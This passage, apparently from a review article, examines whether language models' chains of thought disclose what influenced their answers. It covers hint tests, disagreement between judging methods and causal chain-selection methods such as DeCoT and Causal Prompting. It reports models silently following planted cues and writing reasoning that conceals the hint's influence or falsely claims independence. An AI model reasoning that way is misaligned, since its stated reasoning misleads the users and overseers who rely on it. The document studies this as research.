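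Zaman and Srivastava ran a hint test on three small models, and it flagged at least 80% of the chains in every setting. They then gave the flagged chains two other tests. In the first, they replaced the whole chain with "...", which changed the answer for more than 20% of the flagged chains in many settings and for 60% in one. In the second, they trained the model to forget individual steps and checked whether its answer without a chain changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, forgetting at least one step changed the answer for at least half of the flagged chains that could be tested this way.

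These tests measure whether the chain, or the knowledge in it, affected the answer, which Barez and colleagues call causal relevance. They don't measure whether the model disclosed what influenced it. If the professor's influence leads a model to produce an argument for Hohokam, the chain could pass both tests without mentioning that influence, since removing the argument may well change the answer.

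Zaman and Srivastava also separated two ways in which a hint can affect an answer. Let x be the question, x′ the question with the hint, c the chain written without the hint, c′ the chain written with it, and p the probability of the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is the change in p when the hint is added to the prompt but the chain is still the one the model wrote without it. The indirect effect is the change in p when the prompt has no hint but the chain is replaced with the one the model wrote with the hint. If p is 10% with neither change, 40% with only the hint and 50% with only the new chain, the direct effect is 30 percentage points and the indirect effect is 40.

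When the hint was the professor's opinion, its indirect effect was above zero for all three models on all three question sets. This means the hint changed the reasoning steps, which then changed the answer. But the chains did not mention the professor, so a reader could not tell from them what had influenced the steps.

### Sampling more chains

If a chain omits the hint only because it cannot include everything, another chain for the same question might include it. Zaman and Srivastava had each model write 128 chains per question and measured how likely it was that at least one of *k* chains would disclose the hint. If *n* chains switch to the hinted answer and *c* of those mention the hint, then

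faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* chains out of *n*. Suppose 40 chains switch and 8 of them mention the hint. A single chain discloses it 20% of the time. The chance that at least one does is 61% for 4 chains, 86% for 8 and 99% for 16.

Gemma 3 4B reached almost 90% with 16 chains when the hint was the professor's opinion, while the two Llama models stayed below 50%. More chains made little difference in any of these models when the hint was the black squares or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. A larger reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, improved on all three hints.

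Zaman and Srivastava regard the rise as a sign that the chains are incomplete. They argue that if models disclosed hints at random, the score would rise similarly for every type of hint. But a low disclosure rate is enough to produce a nearly flat curve. If each chain has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 chains have an 81% chance of at least one mention. If the chance per chain is 0.5%, the figure is 8%. The paper's abstract also attributes much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight token limits, but the experiment sampled more chains, not longer ones. Chen and colleagues found that chains were longer when they left the hint undisclosed, which is a reason to doubt that explanation.

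The measure does show that many models can disclose a hint that a single chain leaves out. This could help someone who samples and reads many chains, but for a user with one chain, the chance that it discloses the hint is still the single-chain rate.

Barez and colleagues reply that hint tests may overstate unfaithfulness, but that any notable amount of it is still a dangerous risk. Their completeness criterion is a better answer to the conceptual objection, which this reply leaves unanswered. If adding one sentence to the prompt changed the answer, that sentence was a critical cause, and a complete chain would disclose it. A chain that omits it may describe part of the computation correctly, but it misleads anyone who wants to know why the model gave this answer and not another. Barez and colleagues also recognise that a chain that mentions every hint may still contain steps that had no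 effect or leave out other causes.

### How the judge changes the result

A chain of thought may mention a hint without disclosing that it influenced the answer. Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, then analyses the problem and claims to have reached B independently. A search for the word "professor" would count this as disclosure, but a judge looking for the reason the model gives for its answer may not.

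In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three methods of detecting disclosure to the same 10,276 cases. A search for 38 word patterns found disclosure in 74.4%. A combined method accepted every match from that search and sent the remaining chains to three language models for a majority vote, which raised the figure to 82.6%. The third method, in which Claude Sonnet 4 judged every chain, found disclosure in 69.7%. The gaps between methods were much larger for some hints.

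| Hint | Word patterns, then three judges | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer from unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |

On the professor's opinion, the combined method and Claude agreed in 56.5% of cases. Given how often each of them said yes, they would have agreed in about 53.7% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could:

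κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The ranking of models changed too, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the combined method (98.9%) but seventh under Claude (68.3%).

Young considers both readings defensible, but the stricter one seems better for judging faithfulness in the professor example. The answer changed to B only after the professor's opinion was added to the prompt, so unless the switch was due to chance, the claim to have reached B independently is false. A strict judge can also be too generous in other cases. Claude, for example, counted a chain that mentioned only the "expected format" as acknowledging the metadata. Without human labels for these cases, nobody can say how often each method was right. In Zaman and Srivastava's study, people checked a sample and found that only 36% of the chains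 the judge marked as disclosing the hint did so, and that the judge identified only 31% of the chains that did. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the two additional tests on chains with no hint-related words and reached the same conclusions.

The results for DeepSeek-R1 show how much a disclosure rate depends on the test.

| Test | Disclosure by DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, six kinds of hint | 39% |
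| Chua and Evans, professor's opinion | 59% |
| Chua and Evans, black square | 25% |
| Young, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 74.8% |
| Young, word patterns and three judges | 94.8% |
| Mehta, all trials with a hint | 32.3% |
| Cornish and Rogers, harmful hint | 94.6% |
| Cornish and Rogers, helpful hints | under 2% |

Two figures from Young differ only in the method of judging, and they are 20 points apart. The other figures also differ in their cues, questions and prompts, and possibly in the version of the model.

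### Cues in the prompt and knowledge in the weights

A hint test works because researchers can compare a model's answers with and without the hint. They cannot remove an association stored in the weights in the same way. If a model answers 30 cm because it has memorized the 5-12-13 triangle, that association is present in every version of the question, including the baseline. Dang and colleagues came closer to such a comparison by training a model on wrong letter counts, but this changes the model and takes far more work than deleting a sentence.

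Hint tests also differ from knowledge bias in the cases they cover. They usually count only answers that changed, so they select influences that opposed the model's first answer. Knowledge bias usually supports the first answer, as a helpful hint supports a correct solution. Cornish and Rogers' disclosure rate of under 2% for helpful hints may therefore be a better guide to knowledge bias than the high rates for misleading hints, although it comes from one model and one kind of puzzle.

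A model can quote a hint because it is text in the prompt. It can also write that it recalls a fact, but it has no text to quote when a learned association merely makes one option seem more plausible. If a model often fails to report hints, there is little reason to expect it to report the influence of such an association, and even a model that reports hints reliably might still leave it out. The hint most like a prior belief is an answer presented as the model's own earlier one, and models rarely disclosed it.

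Dhoot and colleagues found that models largely stopped following cues silently when they had to calculate the cued answer from a complicated rule. For most models, silent following fell to about the level without a cue. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed such cues often, but nearly always said so. The models may have needed the chain to work out the cue, or they may have been less willing to follow it once they had written it out. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. A remembered answer needs no such calculation, so in this respect knowledge bias is closer to the simple cues that models often followed silently.

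In practice, cues and stored knowledge act together. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured how a hint changed the answers of three small reasoning models, drawing 200 to 500 responses to each version of a question. They expressed each probability p as log-odds, log[p / (1 − p)], and found that

log-odds with the hint ≈ log-odds without the hint + push

The average push was roughly the same for any starting probability between 10% and 90%, though it varied between questions. It was stronger when the opinion came from a professor than from a friend, and almost the same for a friend as for the user's dog. In two of the models, the push remained positive even when the models were told that the source was never right.

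Suppose a hint adds 2 to the log-odds of the answer it suggests. An answer the model would otherwise give 10% of the time rises to 45%, and one it would give 50% of the time rises to 88%. In the second case, stored knowledge accounts for the initial 50% and the hint for the increase. A hint test would then fail a chain that cites only remembered facts, because it leaves out the hint, but pass one that cites only the professor's hint, even though it leaves out the model's own leaning.

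Tests that plant no cue avoid some of these problems. Arcuschin and colleagues' reversed questions reveal a bias towards yes or no that the model already had. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) also cites work by Betley and colleagues (2026) in which models' own values covertly biased their answers.

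## Choosing among chains by their causal effect

A user who cannot tell what shaped a single chain of thought can sample several and try to keep the one that follows the evidence. Several methods do this with tools from causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates causes from correlations. *DeCoT* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method that most of the others build on. Its main example is a question that GPT-3.5 got wrong.

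The question was which city was home to the heavy metal band that made "Judgment Night" with Onyx. The supplied text includes the fact that Biohazard formed in Brooklyn, along with an irrelevant sentence about Kekal, a heavy metal band formed in Jakarta. Two sampled chains both begin by naming Onyx and Biohazard as the artists and describing Onyx as a hip hop group from New York City. One then adds that Biohazard formed in Brooklyn and answers Brooklyn, while the other copies the sentence about Kekal and answers Jakarta.

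Every line of the Jakarta chain agrees with the supplied text, so a fact-checker would find nothing to correct, but the chain is invalid because its last step is unrelated to Biohazard. Even when there is an error to correct, the answer can stay wrong after the correction. When asked for the genre of *Terra Brasilis*, GPT-3.5 first attributed it to the wrong composer and answered "Brazilian". An editing step then supplied the right composer, Antônio Carlos Jobim, but the model still answered "Brazilian" instead of bossa nova.

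### Stored knowledge in a causal graph

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Wu and colleagues' account of the problem comes to this:

question → chain → answer

stored knowledge → question, chain and answer

Stored knowledge is then a confounder, a hidden common cause of the question and the answer. Statisticians write P(A | Q) for the probability of an answer A when the question is Q. They write P(A | do(Q)) for its probability when someone sets the question from outside, which removes every arrow into Q. If researchers could observe the confounder U, they could compare answers within each of its values and take an average:

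P(A | do(Q)) = Σᵤ P(A | Q, u) × P(u)

This is called back-door adjustment. It cannot be used here because nobody can list what a model has stored, so these methods are designed to estimate the causal effect without measuring the confounder.

In the public reviews of Wu and colleagues' paper, one reviewer questioned the arrow from stored knowledge to the question, arguing that the user writes the question, so changing what the model knows would not change it. Wu and colleagues replied that some dependence is unavoidable because models learn from prompts written by people, and they listed earlier papers with the same arrow. The reviewer raised the paper's score slightly but remained unconvinced.

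The objection seems right. For a single model, P(A | Q) and P(A | do(Q)) are equal, because the user sets the question from outside and the weights are the same whatever the question is. This holds even though questions and stored knowledge are related across all users and models, since people ask about the same subjects that fill the training data. If the wording of the question triggers an association that leads to Jakarta, the question caused the wrong answer. The bias is then part of the question's effect, and a method that removes confounding would leave it in place.

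Stored knowledge may not have caused this error. Wu and colleagues attribute it to a spurious correlation between the phrase "the heavy metal band formed in" and the model's internal knowledge. But the supplied text contains almost the same phrase, and a model that only matched the wording would make the same mistake without knowing anything about Kekal. Replacing Kekal and Jakarta with invented names would help separate the two explanations. If the model then answered with the invented city, its memory of the real band could not be the cause.

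### How DeCoT scores a chain

DeCoT tests each chain by changing the context, meaning the supplied text, while keeping the chain the same. It works in five steps:

1. The model writes five chains for the question.
2. It lists the five names or other entities that appear most often in the context.
3. It proposes three replacements of the same type for each entity, such as California for Florida. This gives 15 altered contexts.
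4. For each chain, the method measures how confident the model is in that chain's answer, first with the original context and then with each altered one.
5. It gives more weight to chains whose answers lost more confidence, selects a chain, and has the model answer from it.

The average causal effect of a chain C is the average fall in confidence. If E is the original context and E* an altered one, then

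effect(C) = average of [p(A | E, Q, C) − p(A | E*, Q, C)]

In the paper's illustration, one altered context moves Biohazard to Chicago, and another attributes "Judgment Night" to Acrassicauda, a band from Iraq. With the first chain in the prompt, the model's answer changes from Brooklyn to Chicago or Iraq, depending on the context. With the second chain, the answer stays Jakarta, so that chain has an effect of 0.

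The method then multiplies each effect by the probability that the model would write the chain, and applies a softmax:

weight(C) = exp[p(C | E, Q) × effect(C)] / (the sum of the same quantity over all chains)

Suppose the model writes the Brooklyn chain with probability 0.4 and the Jakarta chain with probability 0.6. When the context changes, its confidence in Brooklyn falls from 0.9 to 0.3, an effect of 0.6, while its confidence in Jakarta does not change. Multiplying each chain's probability by its effect gives 0.24 for Brooklyn and 0 for Jakarta. Since exp(0.24) is about 1.27 and exp(0) is 1, the weights are about 0.56 and 0.44. The better chain, Brooklyn, is now slightly more likely to be chosen.

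The weights are close because the softmax receives such small numbers. No product can exceed 1, so if four of the five chains have an effect of 0, the fifth can get a weight of at most about 40%. The probability of a whole chain is tiny because it is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, and using it directly would make all five weights almost equal. For the effects to matter much, the method has to rescale these probabilities or take the chain with the highest score. The paper is unclear about how the chain is chosen. Its formula draws one at random according to the weights, but its text refers to the chain with the largest effect. In the example, drawing at random gives Brooklyn 56% of the time, while taking the chain with the largest effect always gives Brooklyn.

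### Gains on the models of 2024

Wu and colleagues tested DeCoT on four sets of questions with supporting text. HotpotQA, MuSiQue and WikiHop require combining several facts, and SciQ covers school science. The table shows the average percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected wording. Contrastive decoding, the stronger baseline, compares the model's probabilities with and without the context and favours answers that the context makes more likely.

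| Model | Chain without context | One chain | Contrastive decoding | DeCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL (11 billion parameters) | 6.3 | 24.0 | 26.8 | 29.5 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 1.9 | 20.7 | 22.4 | 27.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.3 | 26.8 | 28.9 | 34.5 |

The standard errors reported to reviewers range from about 1.2 to 2.3 points for exact match on a single question set. GPT-3.5's gains over one chain, between 5 and 10 points on each set, are well above that range, but some other models' gains are not. Llama 2 gained only 1.2 points on HotpotQA, where contrastive decoding did slightly better, and Flan-T5 gained 1.0 on MuSiQue.

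One reviewer worried that the method needs a context already known to contain the answer. Wu and colleagues then added a test with text retrieved by ReAct, a search-based method. DeCoT raised exact match on HotpotQA from ReAct's 26.5% to 36.7%, and accuracy on the fact-checking set FEVER from 62.6% to 66.3%. Ordinary chains given the same text did worse than ReAct on both sets, and the area chair who summarised the reviews asked why DeCoT, an extension of those chains, should do so much better.

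A more serious gap is that the paper doesn't compare DeCoT with self-consistency, which also samples several chains but takes the most common answer. DeCoT chooses from five chains, while the main baseline has only one, so some or all of the gain could come from having more chains.

The method also needs many extra calls to the model. With the settings above, the model must evaluate five chains under 16 contexts, or 80 combinations, besides writing the chains and proposing the replacements. Each evaluation requires only a short answer, so all 80 take less computation than writing 80 new chains, and they can run in parallel. Wu and colleagues told a reviewer that clear improvements were possible with twice the usual computation, probably with the smallest number of replacements they tried.

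Selecting a chain this way does not ensure that it is valid. One of the paper's success stories is a baseball question whose correct answer is Bill Bergen, the player with the lowest batting average. The selected chain reaches his name by stating that he played in the American League, but he spent his career in the National League, with Cincinnati and Brooklyn.

### Good chains that score zero

DeCoT gives a higher score to a chain if the answer still depends on the context after the chain has been written. But a good chain often includes the relevant fact from the context, so the model can answer from the chain alone. For example, the Brooklyn chain includes the sentence "Biohazard is formed in Brooklyn". If the context changes to Chicago but the chain stays the same, the prompt contains two conflicting statements. The model may follow the context and answer Chicago, as in the paper's illustration,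 or follow the chain and answer Brooklyn. If it answers Brooklyn, the correct chain gets the same score as the Jakarta chain.

The problem is worse for calculations. In the passage with false dates for Gustave Eiffel, a good chain writes 1901 − 1841 = 60, while a biased one writes 1889 − 1841 = 48. If the tower's opening date changes in the passage but the chains stay the same, each chain still contains its finished calculation, so the model will probably repeat both answers and both chains will score about zero. If the model instead wrote a new chain from each altered passage, its answer would change when it used the date in the passage but would still be 48 when it took 1889 from memory.

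A bad chain can also score well. The Jakarta chain scores zero in the illustration because the altered contexts change facts about Biohazard and "Judgment Night". If Jakarta were among the five most frequent names and the model replaced it with Bangkok, the answer might well change to Bangkok too. The chain would then have a positive effect, even though the sentence about Kekal is irrelevant. DeCoT measures whether an answer depends on the context, but checking that it depends on the right part requires a further test.

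Wu and colleagues justify the measure by treating the context as an instrumental variable. An instrument changes a cause, shares no hidden causes with the outcome, and affects the outcome only through that cause. Here the cause is the chain and the outcome is the answer. Suppose a change of context makes the model write the Brooklyn chain 20 percentage points more often and answer Brooklyn 10 points more often. In the simplest form of the method, the estimated effect of the chain on the answer is the ratio of the two changes, 10/20, or 0.5.

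DeCoT cannot calculate this ratio because it keeps the chain fixed, so the denominator is always zero. A reviewer raised nearly the same point, asking whether changing the context should also change the chain. Wu and colleagues answered that the instrument works because the chain stays unchanged. But an instrument must affect the answer only through the chain. If the context met this requirement, changing it with the chain fixed would never change the answer, and every chain would score zero. Each positive score is therefore evidence that the context affects the answer in some other way and is not a valid instrument.

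DeCoT measures the direct effect of the context on the answer, the same quantity that Zaman and Srivastava calculated for hints. This measure can still be useful, because an answer that stays the same through every change to the evidence is suspect, particularly if the chain doesn't restate that evidence. But this is a practical filter that the theory of instrumental variables does not support.

*FACT-E* (2026) uses an instrument to try to correct for a model's bias in judging its own work. The model judges whether each part of a chain follows from the part before, and the instrument is noise added from outside. Randomly added noise is a better candidate for an instrument because it cannot share a hidden cause with the model's judgement. It must still affect the judgement only through the steps being judged, so noise that simply makes the text look careless would violate this condition.

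### The front-door formula

DeCoT's second idea, which its successors made central, is front-door adjustment. It uses a mediator, a variable that carries the effect of one thing to another. In the textbook example, smoking leaves tar in the lungs and the tar causes cancer, while an unobserved gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Under certain conditions, researchers can estimate smoking's effect on cancer without observing the gene, by measuring how smoking affects tar and how tar affects cancer.

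For language models, the chain c takes the place of the tar. The formula follows in three steps.

First, if the chain carries the whole effect of the question, that effect splits in two:

P(A | do(Q)) = Σ_c P(c | do(Q)) × P(A | do(c))

Second, if the question and the chain have no common cause, the effect of the question on the chain is just the probability of observing the chain with that question:

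P(c | do(Q)) = P(c | Q)

Third, the chain and the answer may still be correlated for the wrong reason, since the question shapes the chain and the confounder is linked to both the question and the answer. Comparing answers within each question q′, and then averaging over questions, removes this correlation:

P(A | do(c)) = Σ_q′ P(A | c, q′) × P(q′)

Putting the pieces together gives

P(A | do(Q)) = Σ_c P(c | Q) × Σ_q′ P(A | c, q′) × P(q′)

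The inner sum makes the correction by averaging the probability that a given chain leads to answer A over all possible questions, weighted by how common each question is. Computing it for the Brooklyn chain would mean placing that chain after questions about photosynthesis or Napoleon, where it makes no sense. Each method therefore has to replace the sum with a practical substitute.

### Causal Prompting

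*Causal Prompting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with worked examples. The model writes 40 chains, and a small language model called BERT converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A standard algorithm sorts these into eight clusters. The chain nearest the centre of each cluster represents that cluster, and the cluster's share of the 40 chains estimates P(c | Q).

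For each of the eight chains, the method then finds one to three training questions on which the model once made a similar mistake. It shows the model the wrong and corrected chains for these questions and asks it ten times to improve the current chain and answer. The method weights each resulting answer by the size of its cluster and adds up the votes. Suppose the Jakarta cluster has 24 of the 40 chains, but only 3 of its 10 improved chains still answer Jakarta. Jakarta then gets 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 from this cluster. If the other 7 switch to Brooklyn, and the 16 chains in the other cluster all lead to Brooklyn, Brooklyn gets 0.42 + 0.40 = 0.82.

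Zhang and colleagues compared this method with self-consistency on seven question sets, including the four below. The scores are accuracy for the two mathematics sets and exact match for the others.

| Question set | Llama 3 8B: voting → Causal Prompting | GPT-3.5: voting → Causal Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 82.4 → 88.0 | 80.2 → 85.4 |
| MATH (algebra only) | 56.6 → 62.8 | 58.4 → 70.2 |
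| HotpotQA | 52.7 → 58.5 | 41.6 → 58.2 |
| MuSiQue | 41.4 → 48.1 | 46.3 → 50.1 |

The gains are substantial, but Causal Prompting had advantages besides its causal design. It used 80 answers, while self-consistency used 40, although Zhang and colleagues report that it also did better with the same amount of compute. It was also given corrected mistakes, which self-consistency was not. Finally, it intervened only when the 40 chains disagreed enough, as set by a threshold, and the published scores use the best threshold for each combination of model and question set. These thresholds ranged from 0.1 to 1. If Zhang and colleagues chose them using the test questions, the scores are somewhat too high.

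The method picks the examples most similar to the current chain, so they are not an average over all possible questions. It never changes the test question. Using random examples, which is closer to an average, lowered Llama 3's score on MATH from 62.8% to 53.0%. The selected examples apparently help because they are relevant, as one would expect of ordinary teaching by example.

Removing the weights did even more harm. With a plain majority vote over the 80 improved answers, Llama 3 scored 45.1% on MATH, below the 56.6% that self-consistency scored with the original chains. Many attempts at improvement must have made the answers worse, and the weights limited the damage. Weighting is also a form of voting, since part of each weight is the cluster's share of the original chains.

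The best evidence that the method reduces bias comes from reviews that other researchers had altered to mislead models, for example by reversing the sentiment towards one feature of a product. Llama 3 was more accurate on the altered reviews with Causal Prompting than with self-consistency (78.7% and 73.5%), though slightly less accurate on the original ones (79.8% and 80.6%). With Llama 2, accuracy on the altered reviews rose from 42.6% to 64.7%. A general improvement in reasoning should have helped on both kinds of review. The results on two other tasks are weaker evidence that the method reduces bias, because it also improved scores on the unaltered questions.

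### When the majority is wrong

Voting cannot help if a bias affects most of the chains. *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-3.5. The question lists nine cast members of the musical *Hairspray*, the last of them Marissa Jaret Winokur, and asks for the middle name of the actress cast alongside them. The supplied text gives that actress's full name, Kerry Marie Butler. Three of five chains answered "Jaret", Winokur's middle name, and only two answered "Marie", so a majority vote gave the wrong answer.

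Their method, CFD-Prompting (conditional front-door prompting), chose "Marie". It lets the supplied text influence both the question and the chain, which the standard front-door conditions rule out, so it calculates the effect separately for each version of that text. The model writes 30 chains, which the method sorts into five clusters. The model also picks the five entities most relevant to the question and proposes a replacement for each. Each altered version of the text replaces four of the five.

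Unlike DeCoT, the method then has the model write new chains from each altered context. For each original cluster representative, the method measures the share of new chains that closely resemble it and the share of those that reach a different answer. The representative's score is the product of these two shares, averaged over the altered contexts, with more weight on those that change the most relevant entities.

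Suppose 80% of the new chains resemble the "Marie" chain, and 75% of those give a new name because the text now gives Butler a different one. The "Marie" chain scores 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If 90% resemble the "Jaret" chain but only 10% of those change their answer, that chain scores 0.09. The method therefore selects "Marie", although fewer of the original chains supported it. It favors reasoning that stays the same while its answer changes with the evidence, which is a sensible description of good reasoning from a text.

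CFD-Prompting generates new chains, so it also avoids DeCoT's problem with chains that restate their evidence. But it shares DeCoT's other weakness, because if the altered context gave Winokur a new middle name, the answers from the "Jaret" chains would change too, and those chains would score well.

### What remains of the front-door adjustment

CFD-Prompting's link to the front-door formula is weaker than its link to common sense. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues argue that the question is fixed, so it can count as a constant and the sum over questions can go. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought*, drop it for the same reason. Without that sum, the standard formula becomes

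Σ_c P(c | Q) × P(A | c, Q) = P(A | Q)

This is the ordinary, unadjusted probability of the answer. In the Judgment Night example, suppose the model answers Brooklyn 95% of the time after the Brooklyn chain and never after the Jakarta chain. The formula gives 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.38, which is how often the model would answer Brooklyn if asked many times. Self-consistency estimates the same number by counting answers. The version that includes the supplied text just averages this probability over different texts.

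CFD-Prompting avoids this result because its calculation does not follow its formula. The formula uses P(A | c, Q, e), the probability of reaching answer A in a given context. The calculation instead uses the share of similar chains that reach an answer *other* than A. The method works as a test of sensitivity to the evidence, but its score does not estimate the causal effect in the derivation.

The formula also requires the chain to be a suitable mediator, which it is not, because stored knowledge affects the chain as well as the answer. Wu and colleagues state that a mediator must be independent of the confounder and that a model's chains probably are not. They also told the reviewer that they had left out the arrow from stored knowledge to the chain by mistake. Zhang and colleagues ignore that arrow to keep the graph simple but concede that it may exist. They argue that models usually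 reason correctly at first and go wrong in the last step, when they derive the answer. Wan and colleagues found instead that most of the errors linked to strong beliefs arise while the model writes the chain.

Front-door adjustment takes the first factor, P(c | Q), as it is. If the model writes the Jakarta chain 60% of the time because of stored knowledge, the adjustment still uses that 60%. Even a perfect adjustment would correct only the bias in how the model gets from a chain to an answer, and would leave the bias in which chains it writes.

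A mediator must also carry the whole effect of the question on the answer. The early answers that Boppana and colleagues found in models' activations suggest that chains do not always do this. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports a related experiment that disabled internal features a model uses both to reason and to predict the answer. The probability of the answer changed by a similar amount whether or not the model wrote a chain, and the effects in the two settings had an average correlation of 0.64. The paper suggests that models can use such features through either reasoning or direct retrieval. The results show that a direct route is available, but not how much a model relies on it once it has written a chain.

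### Choosing sentences instead of chains

Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs in Knowledge-Intensive Tasks via Information-Gain Guided Front-Door Adjustment*, start from the objection that a biased model writes biased chains. Their method, IGFD, uses sentences from the supplied document as the mediator, since the model did not write them. It chooses sentences by information gain, which measures how much easier a sentence s makes it to predict the question q:

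IG(q, s) = H(q | nothing) − H(q | s)

H is the total surprise of the question's tokens, calculated from the probabilities that a language model gives them. If the question's surprise is 40 bits on its own and 31 bits when it follows a sentence, that sentence has an information gain of 9 bits. The method splits the question into simpler ones, finds the 7% of sentences with the highest information gain for each, and marks them in the prompt as the main material. The model then writes five chains, and the method takes the most common answer.

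The selection improved accuracy in tests with Qwen3-8B. The full method averaged 49.8% exact match over four question sets, compared with 47.6% when random values replaced the information gains. Without voting, the method scored 48.2%, compared with 46.2% for an ordinary chain, so marking the important sentences helps even when the model writes only one chain.

The causal argument has gaps here as well. The other sentences stay in the prompt, so the marked ones do not account for the document's whole effect. Miao and colleagues offer a proof that mediators with high information gain are less biased, but they start by assuming that the mediator removes bias effectively. The measure could also favour the wrong sentence. "The heavy metal band formed in Jakarta is Kekal" would probably score well because it shares most of its words with the Judgment Night question, which makes the question easier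 to predict. Splitting the question into parts might not help, because the part about the band's home city has the same wording.

### Comparisons with simple voting

Two of the later studies tested the earlier methods alongside self-consistency, and the comparison shows how much choosing by causal effect adds to sampling several chains. The table gives the average exact match over the four question sets that Wu and colleagues used, though each study drew its own questions from them. The first three rows come from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues and the last three from Miao and colleagues.

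| Model | One chain | Voting | DeCoT | Causal Prompting | CFD-Prompting | IGFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.5 | 20.6 | 21.4 | 21.3 | 23.3 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.2 | 36.3 | 37.7 | 37.9 | 40.6 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0 | 45.3 | 47.0 | 46.3 | 48.4 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3 | 38.9 | 35.8 | 39.1 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2 | 48.2 | 48.1 | 47.9 | 47.8 | 49.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.5 | 45.5 | 45.6 | 45.4 | 45.5 | 47.3 |

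On GPT-3.5, DeCoT scored 6.0 points higher than a single chain, but plain voting alone scored 4.3 points higher. On GPT-4o-mini, DeCoT beat voting by 0.14 points, or about six more correct answers in more than 4,000 questions. On Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 3 points lower than voting. CFD-Prompting beat voting by 2.7 to 4.3 points in the paper that introduced it, but only matched voting or scored lower in the other paper.

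In each study, the newly proposed method has the highest average. The researchers may have spent more effort tuning their own method, and the studies used different models and questions. The baselines also vary widely. With one ordinary chain, GPT-3.5's exact match on HotpotQA is 5.1% in Wu and colleagues' paper, 11.7% in Zhang and colleagues', 40.5% in Li and colleagues' and 43.9% in Zhao, Zhang and colleagues'. Differences in reasoning can hardly account for such a range. Answer format probably matters, because exact match gives no credit for a right answer in a longer phrase, so a method that merely produced shorter answers would appear to reason better.

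Results on damaged contexts are also mixed. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant material to the SciQ texts, Llama 3's score fell by 4.1 points with voting but by only 0.6 with DeCoT and 0.8 with CFD-Prompting. One would hope for this from methods that test whether an answer depends on the evidence. Li and colleagues replaced one piece of evidence in each HotpotQA question with unrelated text. GPT-3.5's score with DeCoT fell from 53.9% to 29.5%, hardly better than its 28.6% with voting. The replacement may have removed a fact needed to answer the question, and no method of choosing among chains can make up for a missing fact.

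Li and colleagues warn that the assumptions behind these methods may not hold for every task. Their own method uses a classifier to choose between the standard and the conditional formula for each question, and replaces full chains with short sketches of the reasoning. It scored 61.3% on HotpotQA with GPT-3.5, compared with 57.1% for Causal Prompting. However, choosing between two formulas does not help if neither removes the bias, and the gain could have come from the other parts of the method.

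### Testing the explanation

None of these comparisons shows that the methods work by reducing knowledge bias. One of DeCoT's reviewers asked for a closer analysis of why reweighted chains beat the others. Wu and colleagues responded with standard errors, which show that the gains are stable but not what causes them.

A direct test would first measure the model's internal knowledge, for example by recording its answers without the supplied text, as Wan and colleagues did for questions without a context. If DeCoT reduces knowledge bias, it should help most on questions where the model strongly favors an answer that conflicts with the text, and it should reject chains that end in that answer. If it helps equally where the model favors no answer, the benefit must come from something else, such as filtering out chains that misread the text. Comparing DeCoT with random choice and majority vote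 over the same five chains would show how much its score contributes.

Reasoning models would be a harder test of these methods. Among the models in these five studies of prompting methods, only Qwen3-8B has a mode for long reasoning, and Miao and colleagues do not mention switching it on. A long chain typically quotes its evidence several times, so changing only the context is less likely to change the answer, and DeCoT would score more good chains near zero. Length is a more direct obstacle for Causal Prompting, because the BERT model it uses to compare chains accepts at most 512 tokens and a reasoning model may write thousands.

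## Prompting, steering and training against the bias

Methods that choose among chains of thought are limited to the chains a model writes. Other remedies try to change what the model writes or how it answers by altering the prompt, the form of the problem, the activations or the weights. Some make answers more accurate, some make the answer depend more on the reasoning steps, and some only make the model disclose more of what influenced it.

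### Splitting the question

A misleading cue in the prompt is less likely to affect a model's reasoning steps if the model cannot see the cue while writing them. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested this on a model with the same base as Claude 1.3. In one example, the model must say whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. It first writes two simpler questions, asking when each band formed. It answers each in a separate conversation that leaves out the original question, giving 1996 and 2004. It can then write further questions that use those answers. Finally, it sees the original question again with all the partial answers and replies yes.

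The study compared this with an ordinary chain of thought and with a version in which the model writes and answers its subquestions in one continuous text. The table shows results on 1,200 multiple-choice questions.

| | Ordinary chain | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions answered separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted error | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
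| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

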